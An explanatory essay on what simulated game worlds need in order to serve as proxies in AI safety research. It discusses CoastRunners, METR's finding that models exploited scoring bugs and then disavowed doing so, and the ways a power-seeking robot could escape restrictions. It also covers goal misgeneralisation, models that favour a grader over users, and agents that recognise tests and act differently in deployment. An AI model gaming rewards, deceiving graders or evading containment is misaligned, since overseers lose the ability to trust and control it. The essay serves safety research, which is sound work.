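# What a Game World Needs to Be a Useful Proxy for the Real World in AI Safety Research

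## What it means for a game world to stand in for the real one

A game world is a simulated place with its own rules and objects, in which a computer program can act and observe the results. AI researchers have used such worlds for decades, first board games and later video games. Safety researchers use them to study behaviour that would be expensive or dangerous to study elsewhere. A robot that learns by trial and error in a real kitchen breaks things, and a program acting on real websites may irreversibly send or delete something. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of simulated stand-ins for reality, adds that real settings are slow and hard to copy in bulk. A simulated world used to learn about behaviour in the real one is called a *proxy environment*.

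One of the best-known lessons came from a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. Most players think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program on the game, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

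In this case, the *agent* is the program steering the boat. The *environment* is the world it acts in: the water, the rules, the other boats and, during training, the points. Those points are the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing the next action from what it observes. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The agent was rewarded for points and not for winning the race, so circling the lagoon was excellent play by the only standard used in training.

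DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later classed the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an intermediate reward that makes a distant objective easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best, but it is harmless when it is potential-based, meaning that each state has a fixed value and the agent earns the difference between the value of the state it enters and that of the one it leaves. Under that scheme (leaving aside the discounting of later rewards), a boat gains nothing by circling, because it loses on one half of the loop whatever it earned on the other. Points for targets that keep reappearing are not potential-based. The fault lay in the combination of the reward and the map, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) asks whether the boat would have circled at all with the targets in slightly different places or no lagoon beside the track.

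CoastRunners doesn't teach seamanship, but the problem it exposed is real and has persisted in newer AI systems. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes language models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high marks and disavowed such strategies when asked about them. In one comparison of prompts in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate of such cheating was 80 percent under the original instructions and 95 percent when the instructions asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. The problem also appears in game worlds cruder than CoastRunners. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in gridworlds, where the whole world is a small board of squares. Without any training on the task, the models collected high visible reward while doing badly on safety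 objectives hidden from them.

Realism and usefulness are different properties. How much realism a game world needs depends on what people want from it, and they want at least three things.

### Training ground, measuring instrument, model of an argument

Most game worlds in AI research have served as training grounds. A training ground works if the behaviour trained in it carries over to another environment, which is called *transfer*. Transfer doesn't need high *fidelity* in every respect. Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces a given feature of the real world, so a simulation can have high fidelity in one respect and none in another. Harris, Bird and colleagues (2020) make this point about virtual reality for human trainees in *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments*. A simulation for studying how people catch a ball has to get the ball's motion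 and depth cues right, but the ball need not look like a ball. In their view, a simulation can train people very well even if it seems quite unrealistic to them, and can be useless even if it seems realistic.

What remains is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference in behaviour or performance between a simulation and the real setting it represents. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the performance side an exact form. Write J_sim(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in simulation, with later rewards counting for less, and J_real(π) for the same quantity in reality. Then

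gap(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The size of the gap depends on the policy. Two worlds can differ a good deal while the gap stays small, provided the policy is robust to the differences, so Aljalbout and colleagues hold that exact replication of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. But a policy can also do very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulator, much as the CoastRunners agent exploited the lagoon, and then fail on a real machine with people nearby.

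A game world can also serve as a measuring instrument, in which case the agent doesn't need to learn anything from it. Its usefulness then depends on *predictive validity*, the degree to which results in a simulated test predict results in reality. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that prediction is central to evaluation because declaring a system fit for purpose means predicting how it will behave. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that success on benchmarks and value in deployment remain "systematically disconnected".

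A small gap and a good forecast are not the same thing. Suppose three policies score 90, 80 and 70 in simulation and 50, 40 and 30 in reality. The gap is 40 points each time, which is dreadful, but the order is right, and anyone who knows about the 40 points can forecast the real scores exactly. Now suppose the simulated scores are 51, 50 and 49 and the real ones 49, 50 and 51. The gap never exceeds two points and the ranking is backwards. (Studies that correlate simulated with real scores look for this kind of agreement.)

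The needs of training and measurement can even conflict. People who train robots often randomly vary a simulator's lighting, textures and friction so that the policy does not come to depend on any one setting. Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018) explain in *Unity* that this technique, called domain randomisation, aims to make the simulated variations cover real-world conditions. It may work well for training, but a score averaged over those variations does not necessarily predict performance in a particular real factory.

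*Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* (Lamé and Dixon-Woods, 2020) describes a trial of a new drug-labelling system in a simulated medicine room. Nurses worked faster with the new labels, but their error rate, already low, did not change significantly. An earlier experiment on a computer screen had found a reduction in errors. The two simulations gave different predictions about the same question, and their results alone could not show which to trust.

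The remaining use of a game world is as a model for testing an argument, which has different requirements. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) explains them with an example. Alice has aimed a rocket at the Moon. Bob objects that it points at where the Moon is now, and that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can test Bob's reasoning without predicting the flight accurately, but it must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the journey time. A model with a stationary Moon would be useless for this purpose, however detailed it was. The paper then derives a formal list of such conditions for one argument about AI and extinction.

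CoastRunners owes its reputation entirely to being this kind of proxy. The argument is that an agent trained on an easily measured stand-in for a goal may pursue the stand-in at the goal's expense. To test this, a world needs a score, a purpose distinct from the score, and some way to raise the score without serving the purpose. CoastRunners has all three, and correct hydrodynamics would add nothing. The result shows that the failure can happen and roughly how, but it gives no estimate of how often other agents will fail in other settings. Lamé and Dixon-Woods make a similar distinction for clinical simulation, where a causal relationship found in the simulator may generalise while its measured strength does not.

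### Physics, competition and cooperation

Juliani and colleagues, who work for the company behind the Unity game engine, sort the complexity of environments along four axes: what the agent senses, the physics it acts on, the logic of the task, and the other agents around it. Three properties of a game world matter most for safety research, and two of them come from splitting the last of these axes.

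The first is physics that an agent must learn to control. The agent has to find out by acting what slides, tips over or stays put, because it is not given the laws of motion. In a simple example, a two-dimensional construction task from DeepMind, the agent places a block or glues blocks together, and the simulation then runs until everything has come to rest. Many frames of falling and settling pass between the agent's choice and the result it sees. Walking robots face a harder version because they must constantly correct their movements.

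A game world involves competitive strategy when success depends on opponents who respond to the agent's moves. Go is the pure case because it has almost no visual or physical complexity, and its difficulty lies in the enormous number of possible continuations. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) observes that a computer can reproduce Go completely but can only approximate the inside of a house. Even a perfect reproduction of Go, however, leaves open whether we can learn anything from it about rivalry between companies or armies.

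Cooperation is present when an agent does well only if others do their part. *AI Finds A Way* mentions a team of agents in a cooperative game that learned to exploit its opponents' regenerating shields, and treats this as a parallel to the boat in the lagoon. The teamwork was real, so the example shows that agents can coordinate very well in pursuit of something their designers never intended, and that a high score for cooperation doesn't guarantee good aims.

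### Why DeepMind wanted richer physics

Of the three, physics takes the most work to build, and in 2020 DeepMind explained why it wanted more of it. Much of the field then used the engines of old video games (an engine is the software that draws a game's world and moves the things in it). Project Malmo used Minecraft, ViZDoom used Doom, and DeepMind's own platform, DeepMind Lab, used the shooter Quake III Arena. These engines ran very fast on modern computers. But in the blog post *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence*, Carter, Sanchez and colleagues (2020) judged DeepMind Lab excellent for learning navigation and poor for learning "how objects move and interact with each other".

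Their solution was Unity, a commercial engine that many game studios use. The full paper under the same title, by Ward, Bolt and colleagues (2020), explains the tradeoffs. A specialist physics engine such as MuJoCo simulates jointed bodies accurately but draws less convincing scenes. Minecraft's blocky world is consistent across tasks, which helps an agent carry knowledge from one task to the next. Ward and colleagues gave up some of that consistency for variety. Their agent controls an avatar that observes the world through sensors and changes it through actuators. A separate piece of software, the task, gives rewards and decides when an episode ends. Researchers can therefore keep a world and change the goal, which is useful when they suspect a problem with the goal. They lost little speed with this approach. Sixteen copies of a simple fruit-collecting game on one desktop machine produced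 nearly 10,000 frames a second, or more than five minutes of play per second at the default time step.

This only slightly supports the view that safety research needs physics. DeepMind's stated aim was general intelligence, and its evidence was a list of published studies that had used the new environments. The list shows that the environments are versatile, but not that agents from the richer worlds transferred better, let alone that anyone learned more about their conduct. Juliani and colleagues had already called physical realism essential where a policy must move from simulator to robot. That is plausible, but they were also describing their employer's product.

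Later work has shown that a simulated world can easily look realistic without behaving realistically. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, discuss Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates explorable worlds from a text description. Its preview version stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. They point out that a scene can look continuous even when the system has lost track of an object that has been out of view for long. They also warn that a varied world with the wrong causes and effects can make training less useful. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with bodies, finds that existing simulators are weak at modelling both real physics and human behaviour, and reports that safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail outside the laboratory.

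### Four safety questions, and what each seems to need

A game world might help to answer four questions about AI agents. The properties given below for each question are guesses that evidence could disprove. They apply to worlds used to test an argument. A world used to forecast how agents behave in the real world would presumably need more.

Misspecified goals come first because CoastRunners has already produced a result on them. The hypothesis is that studying them requires none of the three properties, only a score that can diverge from its purpose and some room for behaviour the designer did not foresee. Richer physics would still create more ways for score and purpose to diverge, so it might reveal failures that cannot occur on a board of squares. If agents in rich worlds only repeat the failures already known from crude ones, the extra physics adds nothing to the study of misspecified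 goals.

Side effects are harms that an agent causes while pursuing something else. The burning boat and the collisions were side effects, and the score did not account for them. A world for studying such harms needs things that can break, which Go lacks, and a reason to care when they do. Physics seems like a natural requirement because it lets damage spread in ways no designer had to list in advance, as when a block knocked loose hits another. But a gridworld with a few fragile objects might teach the same lesson with far fewer resources.

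A game world seems to need both cooperation and competition for agents to betray their partners in it. The agent must have a partner whose help is valuable, and must at some point be able to gain by betraying that partner. The two probably also need to interact repeatedly, so that trust can build up and a reputation can suffer. Simulated physics seems unnecessary, since people betray one another in board games. That guess would be weaker if agents kept their agreements in a negotiation game but broke them once they had bodies, territory and goods to fight over.

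The hardest question is how an agent behaves after it has gained power. Its earlier behavior is poor evidence, because a weak agent that needs its partners has reason to treat them well whatever its goals are. Most competitive games are poorly suited to studying this because they end when someone wins. A suitable world would let one agent gain a lasting advantage and then continue, with the others still present and still able to lose something. It would need competition so that an agent can gain power, and cooperation so that the agent has partners it later stops needing. Physics might also matter if it lets an agent gain the advantage in ways the designers did not explicitly provide. If agents turn out to treat others the same way before and after gaining the advantage, the long and expensive part of the game after that point would be unnecessary.

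## Theoretical arguments about what a world must contain and how many worlds are needed

The properties suggested so far for each safety question are guesses about what, for example, a betrayal or a side effect seems to involve. Kovarik and colleagues are stricter. They write an argument in numbered steps and work out what a model must contain to be usable for checking each step.

The procedure can only rule models out. Suppose a model of Alice's Moon rocket includes everything Bob's objection requires but treats the Moon as a point. The model would pass every check, but we still couldn't use it to tell whether the rocket misses, because a rocket slightly off course may well hit something as wide as the Moon.

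### From an argument about extinction to a list of conditions

Kovarik and colleagues apply the procedure to an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their version, almost any goal someone might specify would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. The claim is not a forecast, because it concerns arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may be unachievable in practice.

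The argument starts from the premise that people's values are hard to state, because concepts such as "happy" or "alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics. Any goal that people write down will therefore be imperfect (A1). A world for testing this step can't contain those concepts as ready-made parts (NC1, where NC stands for "necessary condition"). A world in which the agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" is useless for this test. Most gridworlds are little better, because an instruction like "keep off the lava squares" uses concepts that the designers built into the world.

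An agent with an imperfect goal then has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for materials or energy (A2). So the world must let the agent modify or dismantle almost everything in it (NC2). Gather Town, a virtual conference venue, fails this condition because its many objects are inert.

Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment (A3). Kovarik and colleagues add that people would object even to changes they could survive, which might give the agent a motive to get rid of them first. A world for checking A3 needs outcomes that stand for human extinction (NC3). A crash in CoastRunners could perhaps stand for the captain's death, but that is only one person. A perfect simulation of a distant region of space would also fail, since nobody lives there.

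The last step is that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail (A4). To illustrate it, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a useful but power-seeking robot whose owners have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot has at least four ways out, and each corresponds to a feature that a world might have:

- It can persuade a human to carry out its detailed instructions. This requires other agents, or other powerful optimisation processes, that react flexibly to what the agent does (NC4.1).
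- It can copy its code to a nearby computer, which requires a world where agents can copy themselves (NC4.2).
- It can rub out the chalk or damage its own cameras. For this, the restrictions must themselves be part of the world (NC4.3).
- It can use some trick that nobody foresaw, which requires a world with workings unknown to the agent's designer (NC4.4). The lagoon in CoastRunners meets this condition to a limited degree.

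A world needs only one of the four, because one way out is enough for the argument.

Two further conditions apply to every argument. The first, NC0, is that someone designed or chose the world as a reasonably accurate model of the thing under study. An accurate model reached by a lucky guess doesn't satisfy NC0, because the condition concerns how people arrived at the model. The second, FS (roughly, "formally solvable"), is that an outstanding team of experts could find near-optimal strategies for the goals of interest and prove them near-optimal. Some variants of poker satisfy FS, but the real world does not. FS matters less than the other conditions, since a world that fails only FS can still be good for experiments.

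### Five games checked against the list

The table applies the conditions to three existing games and two imaginary ones. The first imaginary game is the whole Earth built inside the shooter Doom, where every living person controls a character and can talk to others nearby. The second is an Earth built in Minecraft. A dagger marks a verdict that Kovarik and colleagues do not give but that follows from applying their wording to the game.

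| World | Attempt at accuracy (NC0) | Human concerns not built in (NC1) | Almost everything can be dismantled (NC2) | Extinction possible (NC3) | A way round restrictions (NC4) | Solvable (FS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, as a metaphor for war | no | no† | no† | no† | yes, an opponent† | no† |
| Diplomacy, against skilled humans | no† | unclear† | no† | no† | yes, other agents | no† |
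| The Sims | no† | no† | no† | no† | not through other agents; otherwise unclear† | no† |
| Doom Earth | probably no† | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Minecraft Earth | probably no† | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Some of these verdicts depend on what the game is taken to represent. Chess meets NC0 if the subject of study is chess itself, but not if it is medieval warfare. In Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, human concerns are built in as pieces if the armies stand for people. If the players themselves are the people, their wishes are as hard to define as anyone's, which is the reason Kovarik and colleagues give for passing Doom Earth on NC1. The simulated people in The Sims are too inflexible to count as "other agents." The two imaginary worlds get "probably no" for accuracy because Kovarik and colleagues say only that most of their contrived examples fail it.

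Doom Earth has real people but indestructible scenery, while Minecraft Earth lets an agent take the scenery apart but gives it no way around restrictions. These imaginary worlds could be combined, since each has what the other lacks. Kovarik and colleagues remark that almost any game with characters can meet NC4.1 if something like humans control them. A Minecraft Earth full of human players would then appear to satisfy NC1 to NC4 with technology that has existed for years.

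Such a world would still be a poor guide to extinction. If an agent dug out the ground under a Minecraft city, the buildings would hang in the air, so even huge disruption need not hurt anybody. A3 depends on disruption being lethal as a by-product, which it mostly isn't in this world. NC2 requires only that things can be broken apart. Whether the consequences resemble real ones falls under NC0, which requires only a serious attempt at accuracy. Both conditions therefore involve physics, but NC0's physical requirement is much harder to satisfy.

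### A world that may be too complex to analyse

Each condition seems to make a world more complex, and Kovarik and colleagues argue that a world meeting all the necessary conditions may be too complex for anyone to prove anything about it. Experiments are the alternative, but testing whether very powerful agents are dangerous may require building them. If neither proofs nor safe experiments are possible, the risk of extinction could be real and yet undetectable by existing scientific methods. A lack of rigorous proofs of danger would then be weak evidence of safety, because simple models would not show the danger even if it existed.

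The first half of the dilemma is about analysing worlds, and a world that is hard to analyse can still be easy to build. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules, meets the self-copying condition (NC4.2), yet no general method can predict how an arbitrary pattern in it will end up. So the dilemma doesn't prevent researchers from building rich worlds and observing what happens in them.

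The other half is now somewhat weaker. Companies now build powerful agents for commercial reasons, so an experiment on an existing model adds only the danger of the experiment itself. Sealed worlds such as Jacob Cannell's simbox are meant to reduce that danger. Extrapolation remains a problem because the hypothesis is about arbitrarily powerful agents, and good behaviour by today's agents may only show that they are not powerful enough yet.

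Kovarik and colleagues suggest keeping models manageable by breaking the question into independent sub-problems and studying each separately. CoastRunners can be seen as such a study, since it includes the flawed goal and leaves out everything about people and resources. But some dynamics arise only when the parts interact. In the second reason for A3, an agent removes people because they object to its plans for their planet. Reproducing that requires a world with both people who have preferences and an environment worth fighting over. Separate studies of resource-gathering in an empty landscape and persuasion in a chat room could both give reassuring results while leaving the combination untested.

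The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a world could meet all of them and still be a poor proxy. Kovarik and colleagues offer them as a quick way to reject worlds and to develop intuitions about better ones. They derived the conditions from one argument, about a single misaligned agent. They expect other arguments to share some of the conditions, but a study of gradual economic disruption, for example, would need its own list.

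### Testing the training process in many worlds

Any single world, however carefully built, may be wrong in a way that matters. Adam Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, proposed a response in the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. Evaluators would test the training process, meaning the code people write to produce an aligned model, rather than one trained model in one simulation. They would run the process from the beginning in many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated inhabitants. The process, which Kalai compares to DNA, might produce a language model in one world and a chess player in another.

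In each world a small program checks whether the result was a failure. Failure can be anything the evaluators care about, such as the AI taking control, somebody using it to kill everyone, or the AI treating people unfairly. Kalai sees this as a way to give a principle like "don't kill everyone" a practical meaning. The evaluators can also let a simulation run for as long as they like, whereas nobody can run the real world forward to see how a deployment turns out. If they tried to build one excellent copy of reality and got it wrong, they would have no guarantee, while a broad range of worlds might still expose the problem.

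This proposal is in tension with NC1, because Kalai needs a program that recognises disaster and NC1 excludes worlds in which "harm" is a ready-made label. If "alive" is too hard to define for an agent's goal, it should also be hard to define for the failure program. The program's job is easier, though, because it can read the simulator's internal records and, provided that nobody uses its outputs in training, no agent has been optimised to exploit its errors. A rough definition of death may therefore be adequate as a check even if it would be disastrous as a target.

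### What 300 clean worlds would prove

Kalai left the theorem out of the talk, but the standard calculation is short. Suppose a process fails in a share e of the worlds that the evaluators' method of generating worlds can produce. A world drawn at random then gives a clean run with probability 1 − e. If the evaluators draw n worlds independently, the probability that all of them are clean is

P(n clean runs) = (1 − e)^n

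and it is lower still if the true share of failures is greater than e. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so 299 clean worlds are enough. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

The 95 percent means that a process with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It is not the probability that a process which has passed is safe, because that also depends on how many of the processes being tested were bad. The probability that a process with failure rate e passes n tests and then fails in the next world is e(1 − e)^n, which is greatest when e = 1/(n + 1). With 300 tests, this probability is at most about 0.12 percent, or one in 800, whatever the failure rate.

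One in 800 is still alarming for a catastrophe, and improving those odds is expensive because every test is a complete training run with its own data and simulated society. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal needs more efficient methods before it is practical. Developers will also want to test more than one process. If they test 100 processes that each fail in 1 percent of worlds, about five should pass 299 tests by luck. Keeping the chance that even one passes by luck below 5 percent would take 757 fresh worlds per process. The calculation no longer holds if the developers study the failures, revise the process and test it again on the same worlds, because they have then fitted the process to the test.

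Kalai said the idea was loosely based on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research, without naming it. The best match is *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, by Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. It deals with classifiers, which sort things into categories, and has nothing to do with catastrophes. In one of its examples, a program learns road signs from pictures taken in Florida, Wyoming and Alabama and must then work in a state it has never seen. The paper treats the states as random draws from a single distribution over domains. Given that assumption, one can keep a single picture from each state, throw the rest away and apply the ordinary theorems of machine learning, since the remaining pictures are independent. The guarantee comes from the number of separate domains. (With further assumptions, more data per domain also helps.)

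Garg and colleagues tried a related method on web pages from several universities, where the task was to tell course pages from pages about staff, students and so on. Some features predicted the category very well at one university and badly at another. Removing those features improved predictions for universities outside the training set. This modestly supports using many worlds, since comparing universities exposed the features that were reliable at only some of them. But Garg and colleagues also concede that no algorithm can be expected to recognise a yield sign if it has never seen anything like one.

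### Whether reality is a plausible draw

The calculation depends on the real world being drawn from the same distribution as the simulated worlds. Kalai acknowledges this and says evaluators would need a distribution from which the real world is a "plausible sample".

Suppose that only one simulated world in 1,000 resembles reality in some crucial respect, and that the process fails in all of those worlds and no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.1 percent, so it has about a 74 percent chance (0.999^300) of passing 300 random tests, even though it is certain to fail in reality. If it passed, the evaluators could correctly conclude that it rarely fails in their simulated worlds, but they would have learned very little about whether it fails in the real one.

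*Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such gaps. It argues that a simulator can only generate states its designers anticipated when they built its physics engine and object library, while real environments routinely produce states that no designer foresaw. This is too strong as a strict claim, because familiar parts can combine in unexpected ways. The designers of CoastRunners supplied the boat, the lagoon and the targets, but did not foresee the circling. Still, if the library lacks an entire kind of thing, random sampling from it cannot produce that kind of thing.

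The best-known experiments on this problem use another game, CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents perform on levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between that kill the agent on contact. The agent earns reward only by collecting the coin. A generator can produce as many different levels as needed.

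In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which occurs when an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Unlike in CoastRunners, where the boat scored highly on a badly chosen reward, the reward in CoinRun was correct, and the agents scored badly on it once the coin moved.

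"Go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well, so the researchers made the end wall permeable to see which the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. One training run had produced two different mistakes about the goal, neither involving coins.

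Counting coins would have made the agent look better than it was. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent was running into coins that happened to lie in its path, and it may have done slightly better because it was skilled at avoiding lava and monsters.

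This agent would probably have done very well on the 299-world test if evaluators had used fresh levels from the original generator, since the game's designers had made the levels easy enough for near-optimal play. But any guarantee would have applied only to levels with the coin at the right-hand end, because the generator could not produce a level with the coin in the middle.

### How often the coin has to move

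When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the variation did not need to cover every case, since an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level could handle coins anywhere in it. A maze game required more variation. The mouse in it had learned to go to the corner where the cheese always was, and it kept using location as a clue until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

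Later work found thresholds well above 2 percent in two of three maze games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute required different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in 10. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, agents in those two games pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 percent. In the third game, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The threshold therefore depends on the world, and nobody knows what it is for a world as complicated as ours.

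They also proved that training may still produce a policy with the wrong goal when only a few levels distinguish it from the right one. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behavior, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops when a policy's average reward is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, training can therefore end with the wrong policy, though the theorem does not establish how likely this is.

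Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second program, the adversary, chooses the training levels instead of having them sampled at random. The adversary looks for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's own. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can increase regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. Ideal training of this kind provably avoids goal misgeneralisation within the set of levels the designers have specified. In practice, when the most flexible adversary was given the exact best possible score for each level, it succeeded in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. When it had to estimate those scores, it did worse than random sampling in the most complex game. If no training level separates the goals, the adversary can't help unless it can create such a level by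 editing others.

Evaluators using Kalai's approach could borrow this method and search for the worlds in which a process does worst. They would probably find rare failures sooner than with random sampling. They would still need a separate random sample to calculate the 95 percent figure, because worlds that an adversary selects are not random draws.

The coin experiments also contain a point in Kalai's favour. Langosco and colleagues used the same learning algorithm in CoinRun, in two maze games and in a game about opening chests with keys. In the last of these the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it trained where keys were scarce. Given plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. The agents learned different wrong goals, but the process went wrong in all four games. An evaluator who tested only a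 finished CoinRun agent on its usual levels would have missed this. Someone who ran the process in several worlds, each with a difference between training and deployment, would have noticed that it tends to pick up substitutes for the goal, without having to guess which substitute matters in reality. (The researchers chose these games in order to produce such failures, so four out of four is no estimate of how common they are.)

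### What all the simulated worlds have in common

Varying the worlds can break a correlation between two features only if some worlds have one feature without the other. However else they differ, all worlds built for training have a grader that gives out the reward. In every such world, an agent that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards will look the same as one that has learned to do the task.

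Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, treat this as a modern relative of the coin problem. In one example, a user asked a partly trained language model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. To measure this tendency, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style that users or developers disliked, and the other learned the reverse. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. In a test of whether the model would keep a promise not to use a forbidden tool, the late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what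 it believed the grader rewarded.

More worlds might even make this worse. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This is plausible because attention to the grader earns reward in every world, while a trick specific to one world earns reward only there. The model is very simplified, so this remains a hypothesis, but it is a reason to doubt that the number of training worlds is a good measure of safety.

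Evaluators using Kalai's format could partly remedy this by including worlds where the grading stops at some point but the simulation continues and the failure program keeps checking, hidden from the agent. An agent that behaved well only for the grader would then have a chance to behave differently. This works only if the agent can't distinguish its decisions in simulation from its decisions in reality. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) makes this requirement explicit in a formal model where an agent is deployed only if it acts as intended in every one of a series of simulated tests. An agent that can tell the difference can behave well in all 300 test worlds and badly in the real one, and (1 − e)^n then puts no limit on the chance of failure in deployment.

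## Proposals for worlds built to test alignment

An agent that recognises it is being tested can spoil the test. Three proposals from 2020 to 2022 for worlds built to test alignment differ greatly on how to deal with this problem, how much physics such a world needs, and whether real people should take part.

### A tank battle with bystanders

*TanksWorld* (Rivera, Lyons and colleagues, 2020), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the smallest world. Two teams of tanks fight in an arena with trees, rocks and buildings. Neutral tanks move through the arena at random, and either team may hit them.

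Rivera and colleagues thought the safety gridworlds of the time were too bare, and in one way too hard. In one gridworld, the agent must avoid pushing a box into a corner, but its reward makes no reference to boxes, so it has to work out that they matter. Rivera and colleagues suggest starting with hazards that a designer can describe and adjust, then applying what researchers learn to hazards that the agent has to discover for itself.

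They call three aspects of their world essential. The first is that objectives compete. In their example scoring, a tank earns one point for each of five enemies it destroys and loses one for its own death and for each ally or neutral tank it destroys. With two neutral tanks present, scores run from −7 to 5. A tank that destroys all five enemies and both neutral tanks gets 3, and so does a tank that destroys three enemies and harms nobody else. The environment reports enemy, allied and neutral kills separately, so researchers can distinguish these two cases or make neutral kills count for more.

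The second is teamwork between people and machines. An AI trained only with other AIs may be a poor partner for humans, who make mistakes and have unstated aims. TanksWorld therefore includes teammates whose policies imitate recorded human play. Tests with these teammates are easy to run and repeat, but the teammates may behave oddly when a partner does something the recorded players never encountered, which is likely to happen in a safety test.

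The third is competition between teams, which also gives tanks on the same team a reason to cooperate. Each tank sees only part of the arena, and allies within radio range pass on the positions of enemies they can see. A team that stays close together keeps the chain of messages intact but sees less of the arena. Researchers can shorten the radio range after training to test how well a policy works when communication is unreliable.

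The list doesn't include complicated physics, and a tank can only drive, turn and shoot. The agent also doesn't have to work out which tanks are bystanders, because its map shows neutral tanks in a separate layer. That would rule TanksWorld out as a test of whether an agent can grasp a human concern nobody has labelled, which is one of the conditions Kovarik and colleagues set. But the separate layer is convenient for studying how much harm an agent will accept in order to win. The paper introduced the environment and left baseline results for later, so "essential" is a design judgement rather than an experimental finding.

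### A world that ends with a choice

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) is much more ambitious. It proposes whole simulated societies in which agents as capable as people grow up, learn, cooperate and compete to survive. A *simbox* (short for simulation sandbox) measures how intelligent the agents built from an AI design can become and how altruistic they are. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", where empowerment roughly means the ability to steer one's own future.

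Cannell expects any very capable agent to begin with a selfish drive for empowerment, because that drive makes it explore and learn without external rewards. As the agent matures, a mechanism modelled on human empathy should gradually replace that drive with concern for others' values or empowerment. Switching too early may stunt the agent's learning, while switching too late may leave it powerful and selfish. Altruism scores will therefore fluctuate early in an agent's development, and one bad result isn't enough reason to reject a design.

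The world has to put agents in situations where their interests diverge from other agents', because helping someone without giving anything up reveals little. Panels of human judges then score what the agents do, and can inspect the agents' thoughts and memories. Cannell would train narrow AI systems to predict the judges' ratings so that the scoring can grow with the number of agents. The agents never learn their scores or that the judges exist, so they can't learn to please the judges. This removes one of the problems with the graders that Højmark and colleagues studied.

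In the largest simboxes, one agent eventually wins and acquires enormous power. It can then give up its own life to revive all the other agents and empower them permanently, or keep permanent power over the world at their expense. Cannell considers this a useful proxy for the choice a future AI might face about humanity. Most competitive games end before the winner could face such a choice.

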